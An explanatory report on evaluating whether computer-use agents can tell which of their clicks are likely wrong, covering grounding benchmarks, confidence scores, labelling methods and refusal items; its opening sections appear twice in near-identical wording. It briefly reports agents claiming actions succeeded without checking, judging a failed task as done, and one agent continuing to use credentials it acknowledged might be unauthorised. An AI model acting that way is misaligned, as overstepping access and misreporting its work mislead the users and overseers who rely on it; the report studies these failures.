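# Measuring whether computer-use agents know what they do not know

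## What it means for a computer-use agent to know its limits

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling. It needs no special connection to a program, so in principle it can work in any application with a graphical interface, including applications its developers never saw. Some of its mistakes, such as opening the wrong folder, waste only a few seconds, but others, such as clicking "Pay" instead of "Cancel", may be impossible to undo. *SafeGround* (2026), a paper on estimating when an agent's clicks will miss, gives erroneous financial transactions as its example of an irreversible error.

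A computer-use agent knows its limits if it can tell, as it acts, which of its actions are likely to be wrong. This is separate from how often its actions are right, which is what evaluations usually measure. An agent with this ability can slow down, look again or ask for help in the few places where it is worthwhile, instead of having to do so everywhere or nowhere.

### The loop of screenshot and action

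Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who use Claude models, describes how such an agent works. A user gives the model a task in words, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model requests a screenshot, and the developer's program captures the screen and sends back the image. The model replies with an action, such as a left click at position [512, 742]. The program performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use*, the equivalent guide for its own models, describes the same loop in five steps.

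The model only produces requests and does not operate the computer directly. Claude can request 17 tools, including several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, key presses, waiting, and a zoom for small print. A position is a pair of pixel distances, across and down from the top left corner of the screenshot.

Researchers call the step from an instruction such as "click Save" to a position on the screen *grounding*. An agent with the right plan can still fail at this step. Grounding is also the easiest part of an agent's work to study alone, because a single click involves no planning or recovery from earlier errors, which is why Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) test only grounding in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 put 87% of its clicks inside the right target on ScreenSpot-V2, a widely used set of screenshots with instructions,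 but 37% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software.

The developer's program can report an error when it fails to carry out an action, but a click on the wrong button goes through normally. Claude may also send several actions at once. In one of Anthropic's examples, it clicks near the top of the screen, types "pictures of cats" and then takes a screenshot. If the click misses its target, the model can notice only from the screenshot, and only if it looks properly. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes "acts as if its actions succeeded" without checking, and advises developers to tell the model to take a screenshot after each step and judge whether the step worked. That advice helps only to the extent that the model is a good judge of its own steps.

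### Monitoring and control

Psychologists have studied the same ability in people as metacognition, which Koriat (2015), in *Metacognition*, defines generally as "knowing about knowing". The standard framework comes from research on memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide mental processes into an object level, where ordinary learning and remembering happen, and a meta-level, which holds a model of that work. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information about how the work is going, and through control it can start an action, let it continue or stop it. Control alone gives a system no information about itself, so it needs monitoring as a separate component.

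In a computer-use agent, the object level is reading the screenshot and choosing the click. Monitoring is judging how likely that click is to be right. Control is using that judgment to decide whether to go ahead, check, ask the user or stop.

An agent can be fairly good at recognising its limits and still fail to act on them. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered a set of command-line tasks so that nobody could properly complete them, for example by asking for eleven records to be recovered when only five had ever existed. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks. In only 26 did it also formally abandon the task, give the correct reason and make nothing up. Some of this gap comes from the strictness of the second test, since an agent that stopped for the wrong reason also failed. The tasks also involved no graphical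 interface, so the figures may not carry over to agents that use one. Chen and colleagues also mention a case from outside the laboratory. In OpenAI's investigation of the 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued anyway.

Developers also rely on control without monitoring. In its guide, OpenAI tells them to have the agent ask the user immediately before it deletes data, sends a message or confirms a payment, however sure the agent may be. This rule is sensible, but it can miss grounding errors because it depends on what the agent *intends* to do. If the agent means to click "Save draft" but clicks "Send", the rule doesn't apply. Preventing that mistake requires detecting that the click itself is doubtful.

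Nelson and Narens are also careful about how much to trust people's reports about their own minds, and I think their comparison is the most useful part of the paper for this report.

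## What it means for a computer-use agent to know its limits

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software much as a person does, by looking at the screen and then clicking, typing and scrolling. Because it needs no special connection to a program, it can in principle work in any application with a graphical interface, including ones its developers never saw. Its mistakes vary widely in severity. Opening the wrong folder wastes a few seconds, but clicking "Pay" instead of "Cancel" may be impossible to undo. *SafeGround* (2026), a paper on estimating when an agent's clicks will miss, gives erroneous financial transactions as its example of an irreversible error.

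Evaluations usually measure how often an agent's actions are correct. A separate question is whether the agent can tell, as it acts, which of its actions are likely to be wrong. An agent with this ability can slow down, look again or ask for help at the few steps where that is worthwhile, rather than at every step or never.

### The loop of screenshot and action

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who use its Claude models, describes how such an agent works. A user describes a task to the model, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model outputs a request for a screenshot, and the developer's program captures the screen and sends back the image. The model then outputs an action, such as a left click at position [512, 742]. The program performs the action and sends the model a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting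 actions or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use*, the equivalent guide for its models, describes the same loop in five steps.

The model can act on the computer only by producing requests. Claude has 17 tools for this, including several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, key presses, waiting, and a zoom for small print. A position is the number of pixels across and down from the top left corner of the screenshot.

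Researchers call the step from an instruction such as "click Save" to a position on the screen *grounding*. An agent can have the right plan and still fail at this step. Grounding is the easiest part of an agent's work to study alone, because a single click involves no planning and no recovery from earlier errors. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tests only grounding. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 put 87% of its clicks inside the right target on ScreenSpot-V2, a standard set of screenshots with instructions, but only 37% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software.

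The developer's program can report an error when it fails to carry out an action, but a click on the wrong button goes through normally, and the software does whatever that button does. Claude may also send several actions at once. In one of Anthropic's examples, it clicks near the top of the screen, types "pictures of cats" and then takes a screenshot. The text goes into whatever the click selected, and if the click missed, Claude can find out only from the final screenshot. The documentation warns that Claude sometimes "acts as if its actions succeeded" without checking, and advises developers to tell the model to take a screenshot after each step and judge whether the step worked. This helps only to the extent that the model judges its own steps well.

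### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call this ability in people metacognition, which Koriat (2015), in *Metacognition*, defines generally as "knowing about knowing". *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) presents a widely used framework from memory research. It divides mental processes into an object level, where learning and remembering happen, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information about how the work is going. Through control, it can start an action, let it continue or stop it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Speaking brings back no information, so a system that only controls learns nothing about itself and needs monitoring as a separate component.

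In a computer-use agent, the object level is reading the screenshot and choosing the click. Monitoring is judging how likely that click is to be right. Control is using that judgment to decide whether to go ahead, check, ask the user or stop.

An agent can be fairly good at recognising its limits and still be poor at acting on that knowledge. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered command-line tasks so that nobody could properly complete them. One task asked for eleven records to be recovered when only five had ever existed. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but met a stricter test in only 26. That test required it to abandon the task formally, give the correct reason and make nothing up. Some of the gap comes from this strictness, since an agent that stopped for the wrong reason also failed. The tasks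 involved no graphical interface, so the figures may not apply to agents that use one. Chen and colleagues also cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where one agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

Developers also rely on control without monitoring. Under OpenAI's guide, developers should have the agent ask the user immediately before it deletes data, sends a message or confirms a payment, however sure the agent may be. This is sensible, but it can miss grounding errors. If the agent means to click "Save draft" and hits "Send", a rule that depends on what the agent *intends* to do is not triggered. Catching this error requires some way to detect that the click itself is doubtful.

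Nelson and Narens also caution against taking people's reports on their own minds at face value. Early astronomers, they write, assumed that the view through a telescope was valid, whereas a specialist in optics examines the telescope itself to find out what it shows correctly and what it distorts. They want psychologists to treat introspection the way the specialist treats the telescope. An experiment by Nelson and a colleague supports this caution. People studied each item on a list until they were sure they would get it 100% right in a later test, but they recalled only 49%. When an agent reports 90% confidence in a click, evaluators likewise need to measure how its reported confidence relates to success.

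It also matters whether an agent judges an action before or after taking it. A score available before the click can prevent an error, while a score that comes with the next screenshot can at best help repair it.

### Where a confidence score comes from

Anyone who wants to study an agent's monitoring needs a number to work with. A confidence score is any number, whether the agent states it or someone computes it from the agent's outputs or internals, that ought to be higher when the action is more likely to be right. There are four common sources:

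- **Token probabilities.** A model writes a position as text, in small pieces that researchers call tokens, and the probabilities it gave to the pieces it wrote combine into a score.
- **Repeated sampling.** The same request goes to the model several times and the score measures how well the answers agree, for example (as in *SafeGround*) how widely the clicks scatter over the screen.
- **Probes of hidden states.** Researchers train a small classifier to predict whether an answer is right from the hidden states, which are the internal numbers the model computes on the way to that answer.
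- **Asking the model.** The model states how sure it is, and *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train it to do so with each click.

The available sources depend on the model. Kumar and colleagues could use all four with models whose weights are public. With three commercial models that do not expose their internals, they had to drop every method that needs token probabilities or hidden states and use only the model's responses. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) reports that estimating uncertainty by sampling clicks and measuring their scatter takes roughly ten times as much computation. Asking the model for its confidence takes almost no extra computation, but Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, that models tend to state high, rounded figures.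 The best source depends on the model and the software.

### Why a success rate is not enough

Suppose two agents each make 100 clicks and get 80 right. Agent A gives a confidence of 0.9 to every click that turns out right and 0.3 to every click that turns out wrong. Agent B gives 0.8 to every click. The agents have the same success rate, but agent A's scores are more useful to a supervisor, who can catch all 20 errors by checking only the clicks scored below 0.5. Agent B's 0.8 matches its overall success rate but doesn't show which clicks are more likely to be wrong, so the supervisor could only choose clicks at random, and checking 20 would catch four errors on average.

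Two models can be almost equally accurate but differ widely in how well they recognize their errors. On ScreenSpot-V2, Kumar and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 hit the target 45.2% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.7%. They also asked each model for its confidence and measured how well the answers separated right clicks from wrong ones, using AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sonnet scored 0.524 and Gemini 0.966. Sonnet's stated confidence was therefore little better than chance for finding its errors, while Gemini's was almost always higher for a right click than for a wrong one.

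There are reasons to be wary of the exact figures. Both accuracies are oddly low, given that GPT-5.4 reached 87% on the same set, and something in the test's set-up may have hurt these two models in particular. If many of Gemini's errors share one cause, they could be easier to recognise than ordinary near misses. Gemini's scores also clustered at 0 and 1, which made them more like yes-or-no answers than graded estimates. Its AUROC also dropped to 0.636 on UI-Vision, a set drawn from desktop software, although its accuracy was almost the same (44.4%). But this drop strengthens the main point, because the same model kept its success rate and lost most of its ability to flag its errors. Higher accuracy does not guarantee that ability either. GPT-5.4, with its 87% accuracy, had an AUROC of only 0.556 on ScreenSpot-V2 by the same method.

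Most published results cannot show whether a computer-use agent knows its limits. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* describes evaluation in the field as focused on grounding accuracy and step success, leaving open the question of confidence in individual predictions. Lin and colleagues find a similar gap for AI agents in general, with few benchmarks on websites, operating systems and code testing whether an agent signals that it is about to fail.

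### An example with twenty clicks

The table below shows an invented example. An agent makes ten clicks in a familiar application, meaning one that was probably in the model's training data, and ten in a novel application, meaning one that could not have been in that data or that the developers deliberately held out. Before each click, the agent gives a confidence score. Afterwards, an independent check, the ground truth, marks the click right or wrong.

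| Click | Confidence (same in both) | Familiar application | Novel application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.92 | right | right |
| 3 | 0.90 | right | right |
| 4 | 0.88 | right | wrong |
| 5 | 0.85 | right | wrong |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | wrong |
| 7 | 0.75 | **wrong** | right |
| 8 | 0.70 | right | wrong |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | wrong |
| 10 | 0.55 | **wrong** | wrong |

The agent makes ten clicks in each application. Its accuracy is 0.8 in the familiar one and 0.4 in the novel one, but its mean confidence is 0.79 in both because it gives the same ten confidence scores in each.

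Identical confidence scores are unrealistic but convenient, because any measure that differs between the two applications must do so because of which clicks were right. Someone who watched only these scores could not tell that the agent had moved into software where it fails more often than it succeeds, a problem that could well arise in practice. Ten clicks per application would be far too few to judge a real agent, since a single click changes the accuracy by ten percentage points.

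## Deciding whether an action was correct

In the invented example, every click was already marked right or wrong. With a real agent, somebody has to mark the clicks, and every later measurement depends on those marks. If some correct clicks are marked wrong, an agent with perfect knowledge of its own errors will look overconfident on them. The marks must also come from a source other than the agent, because an agent grading its own clicks would mostly agree with itself.

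### The point-in-box rule

For clicks, the usual method is geometric. An annotator reads an instruction, looks at the screenshot and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the control that the instruction refers to. A click inside the rectangle is right and a click outside it is wrong. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* gives the rule as a formula:

$$y = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y} \in B]$$

The label y is 1 if the model's predicted position ŷ lies in the box B and 0 if it doesn't. Evaluators need only a stored screenshot, not running software, and they can give the same item to any model.

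One problem with the rule is that real software often accepts a click a few pixels outside a button's visible edge. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with margins of 5 and 10 pixels around every box. In all 16 pairings of an open model with a dataset, the same method stayed best at detecting errors. This suggests that the margin has little effect on how the methods rank, though a wider box can still raise the measured accuracy.

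The box also covers only one answer. If a program has both a toolbar icon and a menu entry for saving, and the annotator boxed the icon, a click on the menu entry counts as an error. Wrong clicks can also count as correct. A browser tab usually has a small close button, so a click that closes the tab can fall inside the box for "switch to this tab". A check on coordinates alone will also accept a right-click where the task needed a left-click.

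Before the rule can be applied, a program has to extract the position from the model's reply, and this step also introduces errors. Kumar and colleagues asked commercial models for positions as fractions of the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave pixels instead in about 10% of replies, until a longer prompt and a stricter parser cut this to about 1%. About 10% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's clicks mixed two scales, with a fraction for the horizontal position and a number up to 1,000 for the vertical one. The parser discarded these clicks. A more lenient parser might have scored them as large misses, which would have made Gemini look worse at finding buttons because of a formatting problem.

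### Four sets of labelled clicks

Kumar and colleagues test their models on four datasets and use the point-in-box rule to score results on all four. ScreenSpot-V2 has 1,272 tasks from consumer software on phones, websites and desktops. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 tasks from 23 professional desktop applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB.

OSWorld-G was built to address weaknesses in ScreenSpot-V2 and ScreenSpot-Pro. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues that ScreenSpot-V2 is close to saturated, with recent models at about 90%, and that ScreenSpot-Pro is hard partly because it uses extreme screen resolutions that ordinary users rarely meet. OSWorld-G's 564 items use ordinary resolutions and come from screenshots that earlier agents produced while working through OSWorld, a benchmark of whole computer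 tasks. People who knew the software well drew the target boxes and tested them in the real programs, which took about half an hour per item. Some targets are very small, such as the gap between two characters where the text cursor should go.

The fourth dataset, UI-Vision, comes from desktop software, and Kumar and colleagues use the part in which a model has to locate a single element. Its instructions are labelled basic, functional or spatial. All 13 models that Xie, Deng and colleagues list for it did worst on the spatial ones.

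The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven models that Kumar and colleagues tested. POINTS-GUI-G-8B is a small model specialised for grounding, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general model of similar size.

| Dataset | Software | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | Consumer mobile, web and desktop | 44.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 95.5% (POINTS-GUI-G-8B) |
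| ScreenSpot-Pro | Professional desktop applications | 27.4% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 58.3% (POINTS-GUI-G-8B) |
| OSWorld-G | Desktop applications used in OSWorld | 31.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 66.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| UI-Vision | Desktop applications | 15.2% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 53.1% (POINTS-GUI-G-8B) |

These figures describe one attempt per item, without tools. GPT-5.4 scores 36.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro in this test, but 85.4% when it can repeatedly crop and enlarge the screenshot. A label collected under one set of conditions may therefore not hold under another, so an evaluator should collect labels under the conditions in which the agent will work.

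Marking an action wrong also doesn't explain the error. Xie, Deng and colleagues rewrote every OSWorld-G instruction so that following it needed almost no knowledge of software. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Accuracy generally rose, so some of the original errors must have come from not knowing what a control does or looks like. Evaluators can test this knowledge separately with questions about the control's function.

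### Near misses and wild misses

The point-in-box rule treats a click two pixels outside the button and a click on the other side of the screen as the same error. They are rarely the same for the user, so Kumar and colleagues also measure how far off each click was, relative to the size of the target:

$$d = \frac{\lVert c - c^{*} \rVert}{\sqrt{w h}}$$

The numerator is the straight-line distance in pixels from the click c to the centre c\* of the target box. The denominator is the square root of the box's area, which serves as a typical side length. A value of 1 means the click was about one target's width from the centre.

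For example, a "Save" button 80 pixels wide and 20 high has a typical side length of √1600, or 40 pixels. If the button is centred at (600, 400) and an agent clicks at (600, 415), the click is 15 pixels below the centre and 5 pixels below the button's edge, so d is 15/40, or about 0.38. If a second agent clicks at (1000, 400), on a "Delete" button in another panel, the click is 400 pixels from the centre and d is 10. Both clicks are labelled "wrong", but the first probably hit empty space and the second may have deleted something.

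The distance is only a stand-in for harm. In a dense toolbar with icons 16 pixels square and 20 pixels apart, a click in the middle of the neighbouring icon has a d of only 1.25 but triggers the wrong command. Long, thin targets cause the opposite problem. In a text field 800 pixels wide and 50 high, a click 300 pixels from the centre is inside the box and therefore correct, but its d is 1.5, four times that of the near miss on "Save". No single cut-off on d will separate harmless clicks from harmful ones. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know what the click hit, for instance from the accessibility tree, the list of on-screen elements that operating systems keep for screen readers.

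Kumar and colleagues use the distance only for clicks that missed, to test which confidence scores are lower for worse misses. The method that best detected errors was also the best at ranking their severity in only 2 of the 16 pairings of an open model with a dataset. With commercial models, the same method was best at both in 9 of 12 pairings, probably because only 8 methods were available for those models, compared with 27 for the open ones. The best error detector may therefore be the wrong choice for someone mainly concerned about large misses.

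### Matching a human demonstration

Checking whether the agent clicked inside a box works for a single click, but agents also type, scroll, drag and press keys. One way to label all of these actions is to record a person doing the task and mark each of the agent's actions correct if it matches what the person did at the same point. Recordings make large datasets possible, such as OmniAct, which has 9,802 items.

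There are usually several ways to do something on a computer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *OSWorld* that comparing an agent's actions with a person's assumes one solution for each task and penalises correct alternatives. If the person copied a cell with Ctrl+C and the agent used the Edit menu, the agent is marked down for an action that worked. Such errors mostly make the agent look less accurate than it is, and also overconfident if its confidence was high.

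Longer tasks create another problem. Once the agent takes a different route from the person in the recording, the next screenshot shows a screen that the agent would never have reached. Evaluators can avoid this by starting the agent from the person's screen at every step, but then the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own actions.

### Running the action and checking the result

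The alternative is to let the agent act in real software and look at what happened. OSWorld does this for whole tasks, using a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that can return to a saved state. The process has four steps:

1. A configuration file restores the machine to a saved starting point, downloads any files the task needs and opens the right windows.
2. The agent works on the task with mouse and keyboard until it stops or runs out of steps.
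3. A script prepares the machine for checking, for example by saving an open document.
4. One function extracts the relevant part of the final state and another decides whether it is correct.

For one task, the script reads the browser's cookies to check whether the Amazon cookies are gone. For another, it compares the finished spreadsheet with the expected one. The agent's method doesn't affect the result, so using the Edit menu counts the same as pressing Ctrl+C.

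The same idea works for single actions. The evaluator restores the state just before the click, performs the click and checks the result, such as whether the right dialog opened. This correctly labels clicks that the box mislabels, since a click that closes the tab fails and a click on the second save button passes. It is the best label available when a script can detect the correct result.

Restoring a starting state and checking the result also takes a lot of storage and labor. A complete snapshot for each OSWorld task would have taken gigabytes, so Xie, Zhang and colleagues mostly rebuild the starting state from files and commands. Even so, the 369 tasks took about 1,800 hours of work, almost five hours each, including roughly two hours per task to write and test the check. Doing this for every click in a long task would take far longer.

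The check can also be wrong. A script checks only what its author thought to check, so an agent that produces the right spreadsheet but deletes an unrelated file along the way may pass. Xie, Zhang and colleagues checked OSWorld in four rounds and still expected some false positives and false negatives. Such faults can reverse a published result. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adds that OSWorld has no automated way to verify that its tasks are feasible and coherent.

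### Working back from the outcome, or asking a judge

The result of a whole task is a poor source of labels for individual actions. If a benchmark already checks whole tasks, marking every action in a successful run right and every action in a failed run wrong requires no extra checking. But Lin and colleagues point out that an early mistake affects the steps after it, which makes the point of failure almost impossible to locate from the final output alone.

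Suppose the ten clicks in the familiar application formed a single task, and clicks 7 and 10 were wrong. If the task failed, outcome labels would mark all ten clicks wrong, for an accuracy of 0 instead of 0.8. If the agent noticed both errors, repaired them and finished the task, outcome labels would mark all ten right. In either case every click has the same label, so no confidence score could separate the good clicks from the bad ones. Across many runs the labels do vary, but they vary with the difficulty of the task, so a score may do well on them only because it tracks which tasks are hard.

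Another low-effort option is to show a second model, the judge, the instruction and the screenshots from before and after the action, and ask whether the action was right. This works for any kind of action and needs no scripts. But the judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If the judge and the agent learned from similar data, they may misread the same unusual icon, and the judge will then approve clicks on which the agent was confident but wrong. This would make the agent's self-knowledge look better than it is. Kumar and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which models that judge images could rank answers but could not score them reliably. That is a problem here because a right-or-wrong label requires reliable scoring.

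Using a model to select test items can also bias the results. To clean noisy training data, Xie, Deng and colleagues kept only examples where the answer from another grounding model, UI-TARS-72B, matched the existing label. This is reasonable for training, but the same filter on a test set would remove every item that UI-TARS-72B gets wrong, giving that model a perfect score. An evaluator who has to use a judge can limit such problems by checking a random sample by hand and reporting how often the judge accepts wrong actions and rejects correct ones.

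### When no action is right

Sometimes the user asks for something impossible, and the correct response is to do nothing. OSWorld-G has 54 such items out of 564. In one, the instruction is to open Firefox, but the screenshot contains no Firefox icon or any other reference to it, so a model gets the item right only by declining to click.

Eight of the 13 models that Xie, Deng and colleagues tested declined none of the 54 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined the most, 21 (38.9%), followed by Seed1.5-VL with 10. Training on refusals helped little. Xie, Deng and colleagues made more than 2.6 million training examples by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots, but the two models they trained still declined only 4 items each. One possible reason is that an unrelated screenshot is easier to recognize than one that shows a mail program's icon when the instruction asks for a browser.

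These scores date from May 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. Overall accuracy on OSWorld-G, such as GPT-5.4's 66.7%, doesn't show whether a model refuses when it should, because a model that clicked on every refusal item could still score 90% by getting the other 510 right.

A refusal item also depends on the claim that no click is right. If the screenshot has an applications menu, a sensible person asked to open Firefox might well look there. In a grounding test, the expected answer is still to decline, but in a longer task, opening the menu would be a reasonable way to find out whether Firefox is installed.

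OSWorld lets the agent explore before deciding whether a task is possible. Of its 369 tasks, 30 are infeasible, usually because a real user asked for a feature that no longer exists or never did. The agent can declare a task impossible with a special action, FAIL, which earns full marks on these 30. This is a weaker requirement than in the test of Chen and colleagues, where the agent also had to give the correct reason. The other 339 tasks were checked by hand in several rounds, but if one is in fact impossible, an agent that correctly says so will lose the mark.

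### Reporting both hold-back rates

Whether holding back was correct depends on the item, which gives four cases:

| | Agent acted | Agent held back |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable item** | Right or wrong, depending on the action | Avoided an error or missed a correct action |
| **Unanswerable item** | Wrong, whatever the action | Right |

A refusal score covers only the bottom row, and an agent can score well just by refusing often. Two hypothetical agents on OSWorld-G each refuse 21 of the 54 refusal items, the same number as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

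| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Held back on unanswerable items | 21 of 54 (39%) | 21 of 54 (39%) |
| Held back on answerable items | 10 of 510 (2%) | 198 of 510 (39%) |

Agent C is far more likely to refuse when there is nothing to click, so it has some ability to recognise these cases. Agent D refuses just as often when there is a valid target, and could get the same result by refusing at random. The refusal score alone cannot distinguish them. Gemini's 38.9% does not show which agent it resembles more, because the published score leaves out how often Gemini refused on answerable items.

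Combining everything into one success rate doesn't solve this either. A program that answered FAIL to every OSWorld task without looking at the screen would score 8.1%. In the original 2024 tests, that would have beaten 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input format. OpenAI's Operator had reached 32.6% by 2025, so this strategy no longer looks competitive, but an agent that gives up easily can still earn those points.

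The top right cell combines refusals that prevent errors with refusals that block correct actions. Suppose that, in the familiar application, the agent had held back on clicks 9 and 10, its two least confident. Click 9 would have been right and click 10 wrong, so the first refusal would have blocked a correct action and the second would have prevented an error. Telling them apart requires the agent to record its best click and its confidence for every item, even when it would otherwise hold back. The evaluator can then label every click and calculate how many correct actions any given threshold for holding back would have blocked.

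## Testing whether an agent understands an interface

An evaluator can use a label on a click to check whether the click landed in the right place, but not whether the agent knew what the button does. An agent can have one ability without the other. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about screenshots and on finding controls. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 60% on the easiest questions but put only 3% of its clicks inside the right control. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a model trained to operate software, put 74% of its clicks inside the right control but scored 40% on the same questions. Both models are now old, but there is no reason to think that newer ones always have the two abilities in equal measure.

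The difference matters for self-knowledge because an agent can be rightly confident about where to click and badly wrong about what will happen next.

### What counts as understanding

"Understanding" is vague, so it is easiest to define by what an evaluator can test. Here, an agent understands an interface if it can correctly answer five kinds of question about it. The list is based on *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026), with examples from an imaginary mail program.

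| What the agent has to know | Example question |
|---|---|
| Function of a control | What does the icon of a box with an arrow do? |
| State of the system | Is the "Send" button active or greyed out? |
| Meaning of the layout | Which of the two addresses belongs to the sender? |
| Effect of an action | What will the screen show after a double-click on this message? |
| Procedure for a task | Which steps set up an automatic reply, in what order, and is the task finished? |

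For these tests, a model understands a control if it reliably predicts what the control does. This definition excludes grounding, which is finding the control on the screen, and leaves open whether the model has any inner grasp of software.

### How GUI Knowledge Bench tests it

GUI Knowledge Bench has 3,483 questions about 292 applications on Windows, macOS, Linux, Android, iOS and the web. Shi and colleagues drew on more than 40,000 screenshots and 400 recorded runs. Some came from existing datasets, some from frames of YouTube tutorials, and some from an agent they ran in OSWorld and a similar environment for macOS. People performed rarer actions by hand and recorded the results.

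Questions about function, state and layout come with a marker on the screenshot, usually a red box around the control in question, so a wrong answer can't result from failing to find the control. Annotators wrote the first questions and GPT-5 wrote more. Shi and colleagues then gave the questions to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without the screenshots, and threw out any that it could answer from the wording alone. People checked the rest.

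There are three kinds of question about actions:

- **Effect.** The model sees a screenshot with an action drawn on it and picks the resulting screenshot from four.
- **Type.** The model sees two consecutive screenshots and decides which kind of action led from one to the other. Desktop questions have seven options, including click, double-click, right-click and drag, and mobile questions have four.
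- **Parameter.** The model knows the kind of action and picks the exact one. The wrong options may include a click on a neighbouring element, a drag in the opposite direction or typed text with a changed capital letter.

The questions about procedure also have two forms. In one, the model puts the steps of a task in the right order. In the other, it judges whether an attempt completed a task, given the task description and the screenshots from the attempt.

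### The next screenshot as ground truth

The answer to an effect question is whatever the software did when somebody performed the action. A person or a model has to write the answer to a question about what an icon does, and may get it wrong. An evaluator can therefore collect effect questions in any application that runs, including one that no annotator knows well.

Good wrong options are difficult to choose. Shi and colleagues use similar-looking screenshots from the same run, along with the screenshot from before the action, which a model would pick if it predicted that nothing would happen. These are much harder to rule out than random screens, but a model might still find shortcuts. If the true next screenshot shows 10:42 on the system clock and the others show 10:51, a model can pick the right one even if it can't predict what the button does.

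The screenshot taken after an action may not show everything the action did. Archiving a message and deleting it both remove it from the inbox, so the two results can look nearly identical. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to open the archive and the bin, or ask the agent directly what the control does.

Researchers have built "world models" that generate the next screen so that an agent can compare possible actions before taking one. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026) reports that such predictions add little once a system has learned to evaluate the candidate actions directly. This is a reason not to treat a low score on the effect questions as proof that an agent will act badly, though the questions can still be useful. They also cover only a single step. *GUI-CC* (2026) tests generated screens over longer stretches by checking whether a real sequence of actions still works in them.

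### The "Unknown" option

In the completion questions, the model can answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", and the instructions reserve "Unknown" for screenshots that do not give enough evidence. The "Unknown" option is a poor test of whether a model can recognize its limits.

Annotators labelled each attempt as successful or unsuccessful. Shi and colleagues created more unsuccessful attempts by removing the last screenshot from some successful ones. For example, if the task is to rename a file, the removed screenshot might show the new name, while the remaining ones show it only half typed. The expected answer is then "No", but a cautious model might reasonably answer "Unknown", because the user may have pressed Enter a moment later. The accuracy score counts "Unknown" as wrong, the same as a confident "Yes".

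Four of the twelve models scored 33% or less on these questions, which is no better than guessing among three options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 16%, and a model has to choose the wrong answer quite consistently to score that low. It could be answering "Yes" to every plausible attempt or "Unknown" to nearly everything, which are opposite failures of self-knowledge. To measure self-knowledge with these questions, an evaluator should count the two errors separately and include some attempts for which "Unknown" is clearly right.

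### What the models scored

The table gives results for five of the twelve models, in per cent.

| Question type | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 83 | 81 | 75 | 53 | 50 |
| Function | 84 | 84 | 82 | 68 | 59 |
| Layout | 88 | 87 | 83 | 60 | 59 |
| Effect of an action | 75 | 71 | 50 | 52 | 22 |
| Type of action | 76 | 73 | 70 | 51 | 59 |
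| Parameter of an action | 46 | 47 | 43 | 39 | 34 |
| Task completed? | 69 | 68 | 70 | 16 | 39 |
| Order of steps | 95 | 93 | 92 | 49 | 55 |
| Overall | 73 | 72 | 67 | 45 | 44 |

The large models knew what most controls do and could put steps in order. They did much worse at predicting and identifying actions. Shi and colleagues found that models tend to answer "click" when the right answer is a double-click or a right-click. This is partly because the rules differ between systems, and in some places a single click and a double-click do the same thing.

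Overall scores also hide errors that would matter in practice. One attempt was supposed to show how to remove the Freeform app from the macOS Dock, but it removed a different app. o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged the attempt successful, and two of them wrote that Freeform was no longer in the Dock.

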